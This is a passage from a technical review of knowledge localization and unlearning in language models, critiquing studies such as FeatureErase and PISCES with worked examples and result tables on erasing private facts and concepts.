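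The best existing method, SimNPO, was good at stopping the smaller model from giving email addresses, but its precision in targeting the right weights was 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A simple method given the true location scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten addresses would resurface. The model that had unlearned in the right place leaked the fewest addresses.

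This suggests that location matters for removing knowledge and not just hiding it, but the evidence has gaps. SimNPO held up equally well for numerical details. It also used a different training objective from the method that was given the location, so location may not explain the whole difference. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same but did not try to recover the knowledge. A study that kept the objective the same and also tried to recover the knowledge would be more convincing.

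Other researchers do find that locating knowledge helps to erase it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. Updating the MLP layers with the largest causal effects made the model forget much of the target knowledge while keeping most of the rest. When random or low-ranked layers were updated instead, the model forgot the target only as its other knowledge collapsed. Attention layers also had a strong peak in causal tracing, but updating them had little effect on the target. This fits the warning from Hase and colleagues about relying on tracing alone.

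*CLUE* (2025) reports that methods that first locate the knowledge, including DEPN, preserve other abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning. But they may do less damage just because they change fewer weights, and only a comparison with random weights can show whether the choice of weights matters. *Navigating by Old Maps* suggests that results depend partly on what the model is unlearning. Circuits for skills that rely mainly on attention change a lot during training, so a location found beforehand goes out of date.

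*Mechanistic Unlearning* supports locating facts in principle and attributes its failures to the usual methods, which often miss the layers where a model looks a fact up. It recommends editing those layers because an attacker may find another way to extract information left in the running state. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes the more modest position that evidence about location is one input in choosing which weights to edit.

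### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, question whether the located neurons store facts at all. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammatical agreement between nouns and determiners, such as "this" and "those". For BERT, they used 283 determiner-noun pairs, each in 1,000 sentences.

The method picked the same neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and a second neuron for every combination with "these" or "those". By the study's measures, grammar was about as localized as the facts in ParaRel, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

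Zeroing the plural neuron's activation made plural words such as "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, even though that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, so Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

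The effect was also too weak to change many answers. Suppressing the located neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, the paper cites an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge, and that the final decision also depends on the rest of the model.

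They also proposed two tests of whether an edit has changed a model's knowledge. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes the model's answer about who treats a toothache, it should also change the answer for "tooth pain". In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, ROME changed the answer to the original prompt at least 96% of the time but did much worse on both tests. In one example, GPT-2 XL named Rome as Canada's capital but still linked Ottawa to Canada when the prompt began with "Ottawa is the capital of". Tests of whether an answer has been erased should therefore include the reversed question.

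For erasure, how much these patterns affect the model's answers matters more than whether they count as "knowledge". Grammar may be an unusually hard case, since nearly every sentence in the training data trains the model on it, and the model may have many ways to reach the right form. But the results for facts are also weak, which agrees with the later finding that Llama 3 kept about two-thirds of its answers after an edit.

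In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified individual weight vectors that encode particular concepts. Removing these vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Standard unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors. These results are some evidence that facts have a location, but a concept is much broader than a fact, so they do not show that an editor could remove a single fact about a concept.

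### Neurons or learned features as units

Another reply is that earlier studies looked for too few neurons and used too noisy a method. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied a similar point of grammar, subject-verb agreement, in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the given input and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

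In the first test, they held every neuron except the top-ranked ones at its average activation to see whether the model still preferred the right verb. In the second, they held only the top-ranked neurons at their averages to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. The second test resembles an erasure, and it worked, whereas suppressing a couple of neurons in BERT had mostly failed.

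This result also bears on the wider dispute over whether to edit neurons or directions in activation space. If features overlap as superposition implies, directions are the natural unit to edit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns such directions by reconstructing a model's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. Many researchers turned to SAEs because they believed individual neurons were too hard to interpret.

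Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the entries of an MLP layer's output, after multiplication by W₂, as the baseline. The layer applies its nonlinearity to each activation separately, which gives activations a special status that the output entries lack. Using activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, they were about as small as circuits built from SAE features.

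A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on the tasks they came from, which shows that a few neurons can control a behavior but not that they do nothing else. In their clearest single-neuron example, they gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Because this neuron affects answers about state capitals in general, zeroing it to erase Austin would probably erase many other capitals too.

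SAE features have also had trouble in practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The test included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) of kinds absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly, was nearly perfect even on these.

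A classifier based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

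The DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs because of this and other negative findings, though it had found them helpful for spotting misleading patterns in its dataset. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods. By December 2025, the team had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to doing work it could check on practical tasks, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

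A deeper difficulty, also raised in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE's features against. SAE features could still be useful for erasure despite failing at detecting harmful requests. The probe learned from labeled examples of such requests, while an SAE learns its features without labels. Detection also requires only that the information be readable somewhere in the activations, whereas an editor has to find the directions the model uses to produce an answer. Chen and colleagues report in *The Knowledge Microscope* that features work better than neurons on that task.

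## Learned features as a guide to which weights to zero

*The Knowledge Microscope* introduces an edit called FeatureErase. Like the neuron edits, it permanently sets weights in W₂ to zero, but it uses a sparse autoencoder to choose them. Chen and colleagues called the method FeatureEdit in their preprint, and parts of the published paper still do. In their test, it removed more private facts than column zeroing, worked on more wordings and did less damage. Neuron edits had done badly on all three, so this would be real progress. But the paper leaves several important details unclear, including which weights the method sets to zero.

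### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has the same overall shape as a plain MLP layer: a matrix, a nonlinearity and a second matrix. Its task is to reproduce its own input. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the kind that FeatureErase is based on. The encoder turns a list of a model's activations, *x*, into a longer list of feature activations, *f*:

f = σ(W_enc *x* + b_enc)

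The decoder then rebuilds the original list from the features:

x̂ = W_dec *f* + b_dec = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Each dᵢ is a column of W_dec and gives the direction of feature *i*. The function σ is JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each feature has its own learned positive threshold, so JumpReLU zeroes small positive numbers that an ordinary ReLU would keep.

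Training minimizes a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term adds a fixed penalty, λ, for each active feature. Training does not specify what the features should mean. The hope is that the sparsest accurate description of a model's activations uses features that match what the model represents, even when superposition spreads each of those representations over many neurons.

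Take the three-neuron layer from the earlier worked example, whose activations on "The capital of Ireland is" were (3, 0, 1). Suppose that the encoder gives three of its features positive values, 3, 0.2 and 0.08, and that every threshold is 0.1. JumpReLU removes the 0.08. If the two remaining features have directions (0.95, 0.05, 0.31) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), the decoder produces

3 × (0.95, 0.05, 0.31) + 0.2 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (2.97, −0.01, 0.93)

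The squared error is about 0.006 with both features and about 0.05 without the weaker one. With a penalty of 0.01 per feature, keeping the weaker feature lowers the loss from 0.060 to 0.026. With a penalty of 0.1, keeping it raises the loss from 0.150 to 0.206, so it is better to drop it. A higher penalty therefore gives shorter descriptions that leave out more of what the model was doing.

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, with over 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. A later collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). When the original collection came out, there was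 no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Lieberum and colleagues also warn that wider SAEs tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so what counts as a single feature depends partly on the SAE's width.

### From a feature to a set of weights

FeatureErase assumes an SAE that takes a layer's neuron activations as its input. The edit then has four steps:

1. Run the model on a query and encode the activations in every layer. Select each feature whose activation is more than 0.3 times the highest feature activation in any layer.
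2. For each selected feature, give the decoder a list with a 1 for that feature and 0 for all the others. The result is the feature's direction, with one number per neuron.
3. Mark every neuron whose number is above 0.1 or below −0.1.
4. Set the marked weights in that layer's W₂ to zero.

The selection uses activations and not gradients, so it does not check whether a feature helps produce the answer. Choosing by activation had worked badly for neurons but should work better for features, because each feature is supposed to be active on only a small part of the text. However, a feature that responds to any request for a phone number would still pass the cutoff on a question about one person's number.

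Comparing features across layers also requires their activations to be on a common scale. Lieberum and colleagues found that raw activations in Gemma 2 can vary in size by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Unless the SAEs correct for this, a single cutoff will mostly select features from the layers with the largest activations.

Because of the 0.1 cutoff in the third step, the edit works only on features that are concentrated in a small share of the neurons. During training, Gemma Scope keeps every decoder column at length 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. An entry above 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to that sum, so a feature can mark at most 99 neurons. A direction spread evenly over all 9,216 neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 2B would have entries of about 0.01 and mark none.

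The cutoff means little unless the columns have a fixed length. An SAE can halve the length of a feature's direction vector and double the feature's activation without changing the reconstruction, but fewer neurons would then pass the cutoff. Chen and colleagues do not mention fixing the length in the SAEs whose training settings they give.

### What the last step zeroes

The printed formulas do not support Chen and colleagues' claim that FeatureErase is more precise than column zeroing because it changes selected weights instead of whole columns. A comparison table in their appendix repeats the claim, listing "entire columns" for neuron editing and "selective positions" for FeatureErase.

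Each marked position is described by a layer *l*, a column *c* and a row *i*. The column is the marked neuron, which makes sense, but the row is the number of the feature. With four features per neuron, as in the main experiments, an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has 36,864 features, while W₂ has only 2,304 rows, so most features have no corresponding row. Even when a row has the same number as a feature, the two are unrelated, because the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary.

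The final formula sets W₂ to zero at layer *l* and column *c* without specifying a row, so read literally, it zeroes the entire column. FeatureErase would then be column zeroing with a different way of choosing the neurons.

In the earlier three-neuron layer, the value vectors were (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first coordinate was the score of "Dublin". On the query about Ireland's capital, the strongest feature has an activation of 3, so the cutoff is 0.9, and the weaker feature, at 0.2, falls below it. The strongest feature's direction is (0.95, 0.05, 0.31), which marks neurons 1 and 3. The table shows the score of "Dublin" after each version of the edit.

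| Version of the edit | The query | A paraphrase | "James Joyce was born in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Zero neuron 1 only, as in the earlier example | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Zero the whole columns of neurons 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero one weight in each column, feature is number 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero one weight in each column, feature is number 2 | 7 | 4.4 | 2 |

The feature identifies neuron 3, which the attribution score did not pick out, so zeroing whole columns now works on the paraphrase too. This is a plausible reason for better generalization. But the edit still erases Joyce's birthplace, because neurons chosen through a feature can also support other facts, as neuron 1 does here.

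In the single-weight version, the feature's number determines which coordinate the edit removes. If the feature happens to be number 1, the edit removes the "Dublin" coordinate from both value vectors and leaves the other coordinate alone. If the same feature is number 2, the edit removes the other coordinate, and "Dublin" keeps its full score. If its number is above 2, there is no row to edit.

Only the whole-column version makes mechanical sense as written. A finer edit would need a rule for choosing which part of a value vector to remove. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' rule is to subtract a feature's direction from the value vector and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues may have used a rule that they did not publish. They promised to release their code, but their paper doesn't link to it, and they call their way of mapping features back to weights preliminary and "suboptimal".

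### Which autoencoders the study used

The SAEs cannot all have come from Gemma Scope, although the main text attributes them to it. Chen and colleagues examine features at three places in each block: the residual stream after the attention layer, the MLP activations, and the residual stream after the MLP layer.

| Place | Numbers per token in Gemma 2 2B | In Gemma Scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Running state after attention | 2,304 | No |
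| Neuron activations inside the MLP layer | 9,216 | No |
| Output of the MLP layer, after normalization | 2,304 | Yes |
| Running state after the MLP layer | 2,304 | Yes |

Gemma Scope also includes SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads, before the attention layer combines them, but not the SAEs on neuron activations that FeatureErase needs. Decoding a feature from one of its MLP SAEs gives 2,304 numbers, one per row of W₂, which correspond to coordinates of the running state rather than to neurons.

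The dictionary sizes do not match either. Gemma Scope's widths are all powers of two, starting at 16,384. Chen and colleagues report results for 9,216 features and two, four and eight times as many, and settle on 36,864.

They must therefore have trained at least some SAEs themselves, and an appendix gives training settings: a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 256, up to 100 passes through the data and a sigmoid activation. But the same appendix describes the SAEs as using JumpReLU, which conflicts with the sigmoid. A sigmoid's output also never exceeds 1, while the paper's plots show feature activations up to about 20. The formulas also use the transpose of the encoder as the decoder. Gemma Scope's decoders start as the transpose of the encoder, but Lieberum and colleagues let the two matrices change independently during training, so the transpose of a finished encoder is not the decoder.

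For 36,864 features and 9,216 neurons, the encoder alone has about 340 million weights per layer, or 8.8 billion over 26 layers. That is more than three times as many as Gemma 2 2B itself has. Chen and colleagues do not report what text they used to train SAEs of this size, or how much. The choice of text could matter a great deal, because an SAE would have a chance to learn features for the test facts in particular only if it were trained on them.

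Chen and colleagues are also inconsistent about which features they used for erasing. They write that they extracted "post-MLP features" for the erasure test, a term they use elsewhere for features of the running state after the MLP layer. Yet their limitations section, in a restriction absent from the preprint, limits FeatureErase to SAEs trained on MLP layers and excludes the running state. Perhaps the erasure test used features of the neuron activations and the paper mislabels them. If so, the features that did best in the comparison below are not the ones that guided the edit.

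The paper's case for ignoring dictionary size is also hard to understand. Chen and colleagues used the position of each active feature in an SAE with 9,216 features to predict its position in a larger one. If the larger SAE has twice as many features, for example, feature 100 should become feature 200 or 201. They found overlaps of 88% to 94% between predicted and actual positions. But ordinary training does not put related features next to each other, or in the same order in two separate SAEs. Random positions would overlap this much only if most features counted as active, which would mean the SAE was not sparse. Some unreported link between the SAEs, such as a shared starting point, could also explain the result.

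### Comparing features and neurons by switching them off

Before editing any weights, Chen and colleagues compared features and neurons as units of analysis on facts from ParaRel. They located neurons with AMIG and set their activations to zero. For features, they encoded the activations, set the selected features to zero, decoded the rest and put the result back into the model. The table gives the average relative fall in the probability of the correct answer and an interpretability score.

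| Units | Fall in probability, 2B | Fall in probability, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state after the MLP layer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features of the state after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Removing one feature of the state after the MLP layer cut the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron. But on the smaller model, features of the state after attention did slightly worse than neurons.

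The comparison favors features partly because Chen and colleagues measure the drop relative to the unmodified model. Decoding never reproduces the original activations perfectly, so their figure for features includes any harm from imperfect reconstruction, whereas zeroing neurons involves no reconstruction. A fairer baseline would be the model's answer after encoding and decoding with every feature left in place. This matters most for features taken from the model's running state (the residual stream). Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing this state with an SAE's reconstruction consistently hurt Gemma 2's predictions more than doing the same with the output of an MLP or attention layer.

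Removing a "Dublin" feature from the running state has another advantage: it removes contributions from attention layers and many MLP layers at once, whereas zeroing a neuron removes only what that neuron adds. A large effect from this does not show that an edit to W₂ could achieve the same. Features of the MLP activations are more comparable to neurons, and they still had a much larger effect than neurons did, at 0.73 and 0.78.

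Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing MLP activations into directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, cut the probability by 0.45 on the 2B model and 0.41 on the 9B model. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, cut it by 0.58 and 0.52, and random directions cut it by 0.05 and 0.03. The low figures for random directions do not settle the question about reconstruction, because an SAE, unlike a full set of perpendicular directions, cannot reproduce the activations exactly.

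### Interpretability and unrelated facts

The interpretability score measures how well another language model can predict how active a unit will be. For each unit, Chen and colleagues ran 20 facts through Gemma and showed the three with the highest activations to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini then predicted the unit's activation on six new facts, three with high activations and three chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

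This procedure suits units that are usually inactive. If a feature is zero on the random facts and strongly active on the others, the predicting model only has to sort six facts into two groups. A neuron that is moderately active on everything is harder to predict, even if it has a clear function. More broadly, the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that a unit can score well on such measures without reflecting anything the model learned.

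Chen and colleagues tested whether features and neurons respond to unrelated facts. They chose five relations, including people's employers and countries' official languages, and found the features and neurons associated with them. They then assembled sets of 2,591 facts in which the share belonging to these relations rose from 0% to 100%. The features were nearly inactive at 0% and became more active as the share rose, while the neurons were clearly active even at 0%.

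The table gives the difference in activation between pairs of sets, divided by the spread of the activations (a measure called Cohen's d). Higher numbers mean clearer separation.

| Shares compared | 2B features | 2B neurons | 9B features | 9B neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 1.25 | 2.27 | 0.62 | 2.53 |
| 20% and 40% | 5.29 | 3.14 | 4.77 | 1.33 |
| 40% and 60% | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.01 | 0.85 |
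| 60% and 80% | 3.04 | −0.13 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| 80% and 100% | 1.61 | 0.56 | 3.97 | 0.77 |
| 0% and 100% | 11.43 | 6.87 | 12.18 | 5.00 |

Features separated the extremes much better than neurons, though neurons did better at the lowest step in both models. Each step replaces about 518 unrelated facts with related ones, so a plain average over the facts should change by about the same amount each time. But the average for neurons hardly changed between 60% and 100%, so either the measure is not a plain average or something else changed between sets.

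The larger problem for erasure is that this test compares relations, not individual facts. A feature that responds to every question about employers would score very well, but using it to erase one person's employer could damage what the model knows about other people's employers.

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested features on a task closer to knowledge editing, which was to change the country GPT-2 small assigns to a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. For each of four public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a mask was trained to pick the best features to swap, so a poor selection rule could not explain a bad result. The SAEs struggled to match plain neurons, and none came close to directions learned with supervision for this task. The result is a direct counterexample to the idea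 that features generally separate related facts better than neurons do, although GPT-2 small is a very small model and better SAEs have appeared since.

### Erasing invented private facts

To test erasure, Chen and colleagues built PrivacyParaRel, a dataset of 1,500 invented facts split equally among phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses. Each fact has six wordings. For example, "Casey Thompson's phone number is" should be completed with "555-234-5678", and another template asks how to reach the person by phone. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B on the dataset, then tried to erase the facts with FeatureErase or by zeroing the columns of neurons that AMIG had located.

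| Measure | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Generalization | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Locality | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Perplexity | +12.8% | +36.6% | +8.2% | +23.4% |

The written summary matches these results on which method did better on each measure, but it rounds FeatureErase's locality up to about 0.7. The printed formula for perplexity has the sign reversed, which would make an increase negative. Since Chen and colleagues treat smaller numbers as less damage, the figures must be increases in perplexity.

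FeatureErase did better than column zeroing on every measure in both models. Its biggest advantage was in generalization to reworded questions, where it scored almost as high as on the wording used for the edit. After column zeroing, the 2B model still answered 75% of the reworded questions about private facts, compared with 23% after FeatureErase. However, after FeatureErase the 2B model still gave 19% of the private answers in the wording used for the edit, and it answered only 60% of the unrelated questions correctly.

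Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller side effects to the need for fewer edits, but they do not report how many weights either method set to zero or indicate that they matched the numbers. The numbers could differ widely. Twenty neurons in Gemma 2 2B have 46,080 weights in their columns. A single feature with a direction of length 1 could mark up to 99 neurons, which is 228,096 weights if the edit zeroes whole columns and only 99 if it zeroes one weight in each. Without the actual counts, it is unclear whether features find better neurons or one method had a better cutoff. They also did not compare the results with zeroing random neurons, which had accounted for more than half of DEPN's effect.

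The facts may have been unusually easy to erase. A phone number in this dataset has ten digits, and if the test requires an exact match, one wrong digit counts as successful erasure even if the model still outputs the other nine correctly. General damage to the model could easily cause such errors. The email addresses, by contrast, may be too easy to guess. Each consists of the person's name, a number from 1 to 999 and one of ten domains, so anyone who knows the format has fewer than 10,000 possibilities to try.

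Generalizing to other wordings is also probably less demanding here than it sounds. Chen and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned the models on all six wordings, so the models had already seen the "other" wordings with the same answer. Results could differ for a user's own wording.

It is also unclear how an SAE could represent these facts. An SAE trained on the original model could not have learned a feature for Casey Thompson's phone number, because the model did not know the number yet. However, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version, judging by the effect on the model's predictions. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses existing features, while adding some new ones. Features from the original model might therefore capture "phone number" or "first name" but miss the link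 between a particular person and their number. Erasing those broader features would make the model worse at phone numbers in general.

The dataset would allow a good test of this. It combines 30 first names with 30 surnames, giving 900 possible names for 1,500 facts, so some names must have more than one kind of fact. An editor could erase a person's phone number and check whether the model still knows that person's email address, or erase one number and check the others. Chen and colleagues report only one locality score and do not describe the unrelated questions used to compute it.

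### Why the neuron edit scored so low on locality

The neuron edit did far more damage in this test than in the same group's earlier work. Using one wording's neurons in Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues measured a locality of 0.83 to 0.90 in *Knowledge Localization*, compared with 0.19 and 0.20 here. If the new baseline was unusually weak, that would account for part of FeatureErase's advantage.

One difference is that the earlier study's measure counted unchanged answers, while the new one counts only correct answers. A model that could answer few of the questions would score low on the new measure even without an edit.

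But this cannot explain the whole gap. Assuming both methods were tested on the same questions, the 2B model still answered 60% of them correctly after FeatureErase, so it could presumably answer at least that many before either edit. After the neuron edit, it answered only 19% correctly, a loss of more than two-thirds. Even if every answer that was wrong beforehand stayed the same, at most 59% of the answers would count as preserved under the old definition.

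The number of facts erased together is a more likely explanation. When Chen and colleagues edited 100 facts in sequence in Llama 3, locality was only 0.48 with neurons found from one wording of each fact, and perplexity rose by 37%, close to the 36.6% for Gemma 2 2B. The paper that tested Gemma 2 2B does not give the number of facts per edit. If the researchers erased all 1,500 private facts from one copy of the model, and each fact had 20 neurons of its own, they would have zeroed 30,000 neurons, or one in eight. Many facts would share neurons, but the edit would still be very large.

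Longer answers may have added to the damage. Most ParaRel answers are a single word, while a phone number or an address has many tokens, and each token may involve more neurons. Gemma 2 also normalizes its MLP outputs, which Llama 3 does not, and this may have increased the side effects.

None of this explains why the model could still answer 75% of the reworded private questions after the neuron edit but lost most of its unrelated answers. Zeroing thousands of neurons should damage both. Recent fine-tuning may have made the private facts unusually robust, or the unrelated questions may have been harder and their answers more easily disrupted. Testing both methods on one fact at a time, with the same number of columns zeroed in each and in a random set for comparison, would show how much of FeatureErase's advantage comes from the features.

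## Removing a feature direction from the columns instead of deleting them

Zeroing a neuron's column removes everything the neuron writes to the running state, including parts that other facts depend on. If an editor knows which direction in that state carries the unwanted knowledge, they can instead subtract only that direction from the column and keep the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues based their method, PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept EraSure), on this idea, though it changes the columns more drastically than simple subtraction does.

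### Subtracting one direction

Let v be a column of W₂ and f a direction of length 1. The edit is

new v = v − (f·v) f

The dot product f·v measures how far the column v points along f. If v = (3, 4) and f = (1, 0), then f·v = 3, and removing the part along f turns the column into (0, 4), whereas zeroing would leave (0, 0). After the edit, the neuron adds nothing along f, whatever its activation, and what it adds at right angles to f is unchanged. The two edits give the same result only when the whole column lies along f.

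In the three-neuron layer from the earlier examples, neurons 1 and 3 both support "Dublin", the first coordinate. The table shows the layer's output when an editor zeroes both columns and when the editor instead subtracts (1, 0) from each.

| Prompt | Before | Both columns zeroed | "Dublin" direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query used for the edit | (7, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A paraphrase of it | (4.4, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
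| "James Joyce was born in" | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Subtracting the direction preserves the second coordinate, which zeroing destroys on the first two prompts. It does not preserve the model's recall of Joyce's birthplace, because the direction represents the word "Dublin" and not the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

The formula can also subtract the wrong amount when features overlap. Suppose a column v is 2f + 3g, where g is another feature of length 1 and f·g = 0.5. Then f·v = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the formula subtracts 3.5f, although only 2f belongs to the unwanted feature. A method that first splits the column into its features could subtract 2f and leave 3g intact. PISCES tries to do this with a sparse autoencoder.

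### How PISCES edits a column

The method has five steps:

1. Multiply each SAE feature's direction by the matrix that turns the running state into vocabulary scores. This gives the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most.
2. Keep the features whose most extreme tokens concern the concept.
3. Encode every column of W₂ with the SAE. Select the columns in which a kept feature reaches at least a fraction τ of its highest value in any column.
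4. In those columns, set the feature to a negative value: −μ times its highest value.
5. Decode the result and write it back into W₂.

The first two steps involve some human judgment. For the culture of Greece, Gur-Arieh and colleagues picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and a program added variants and near neighbors such as "Athenian" and "Griechenland". A feature became a candidate if more than four of its tokens were on the list. A person then rejected candidates that were too broad, such as one that also promoted "Italians" and "Spaniards". Finally, the researchers dropped any feature whose removal noticeably lowered the model's score on validation questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

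PISCES uses SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP layers, such as those in Gemma Scope. A layer's output is a sum of columns, so each column lies in the same vector space as the output. This avoids the mismatch in FeatureErase, where a feature is a set of neurons with no direction within a column.

The argument is less exact for Gemma 2. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on the normalized output, so the columns are slightly distorted as inputs to the SAE unless the editor applies the normalization's learned factors to them. A single column may also differ from anything in the SAE's training data, which consisted of sums over many neurons.

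The SAE introduces errors when it rebuilds the column. If it turns (3, 4) into (2.9, 3.7) before any edit, removing the first feature leaves (0, 3.7) instead of (0, 4), which weakens a part of the column unrelated to the concept. These errors add up over many columns, so PISCES edits only the columns above the threshold. An editor could also avoid them by calculating the change to the unwanted feature and adding only that change to the original column.

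The negative values in step 4 make PISCES change a column much more than the subtraction formula does. Suppose the feature's value is 3 in the column (3, 4) and its highest value in any column is 5. The smallest μ that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried was 4, which sets the feature to −20 and turns the column into (−20, 4). The neuron now pushes hard against the concept, whereas subtraction would leave it neutral. In Gemma 2, a column this long would also shrink the other neurons' share of the normalized output whenever its neuron was active.

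Pushing a column in the direction that suppresses the concept requires knowing the sign of the neuron's activation, which can be negative in a gated layer. PISCES runs text about the concept through the model and uses the sign that occurs most often. On any input where the activation has the opposite sign, the edited neuron would strongly promote the concept. Plain subtraction avoids this risk because it leaves the column with no component along f, so the neuron adds nothing in that direction at any activation.

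### Results on eleven concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns, uranium and the Republic of Ireland, from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with four other methods:

- MEMIT edits W₂ fact by fact.
- AlphaEdit makes similar edits but restricts them to directions that should not affect other knowledge.
- ELM, which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, uses the model's own judgment of what text concerns the concept to train a small update that makes such text less likely.
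- RMU trains the model to turn its internal representations of the concept into random vectors while preserving those of other text.

For each method, model and concept, the researchers tried 100 settings and kept the one that scored best on validation questions. They then asked 50 new questions about the concept, and another language model judged the answers. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. To measure coherence, they scored the model's responses to 50 everyday instructions. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's, so a good method has a low number in the concept column and high numbers elsewhere.

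| Model | Method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 |
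| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

On Gemma, PISCES erased about as much as ELM and did far less damage to similar subjects. Its lead over RMU was smaller. The margins of error for similar subjects overlapped (84.1 ± 5 and 77.2 ± 5.2), though the difference on MMLU was clear. On Llama, PISCES and RMU were nearly tied on all four measures. PISCES also benefited from a person checking its features and from a filter based on MMLU questions, and the other methods had no equivalent of either.

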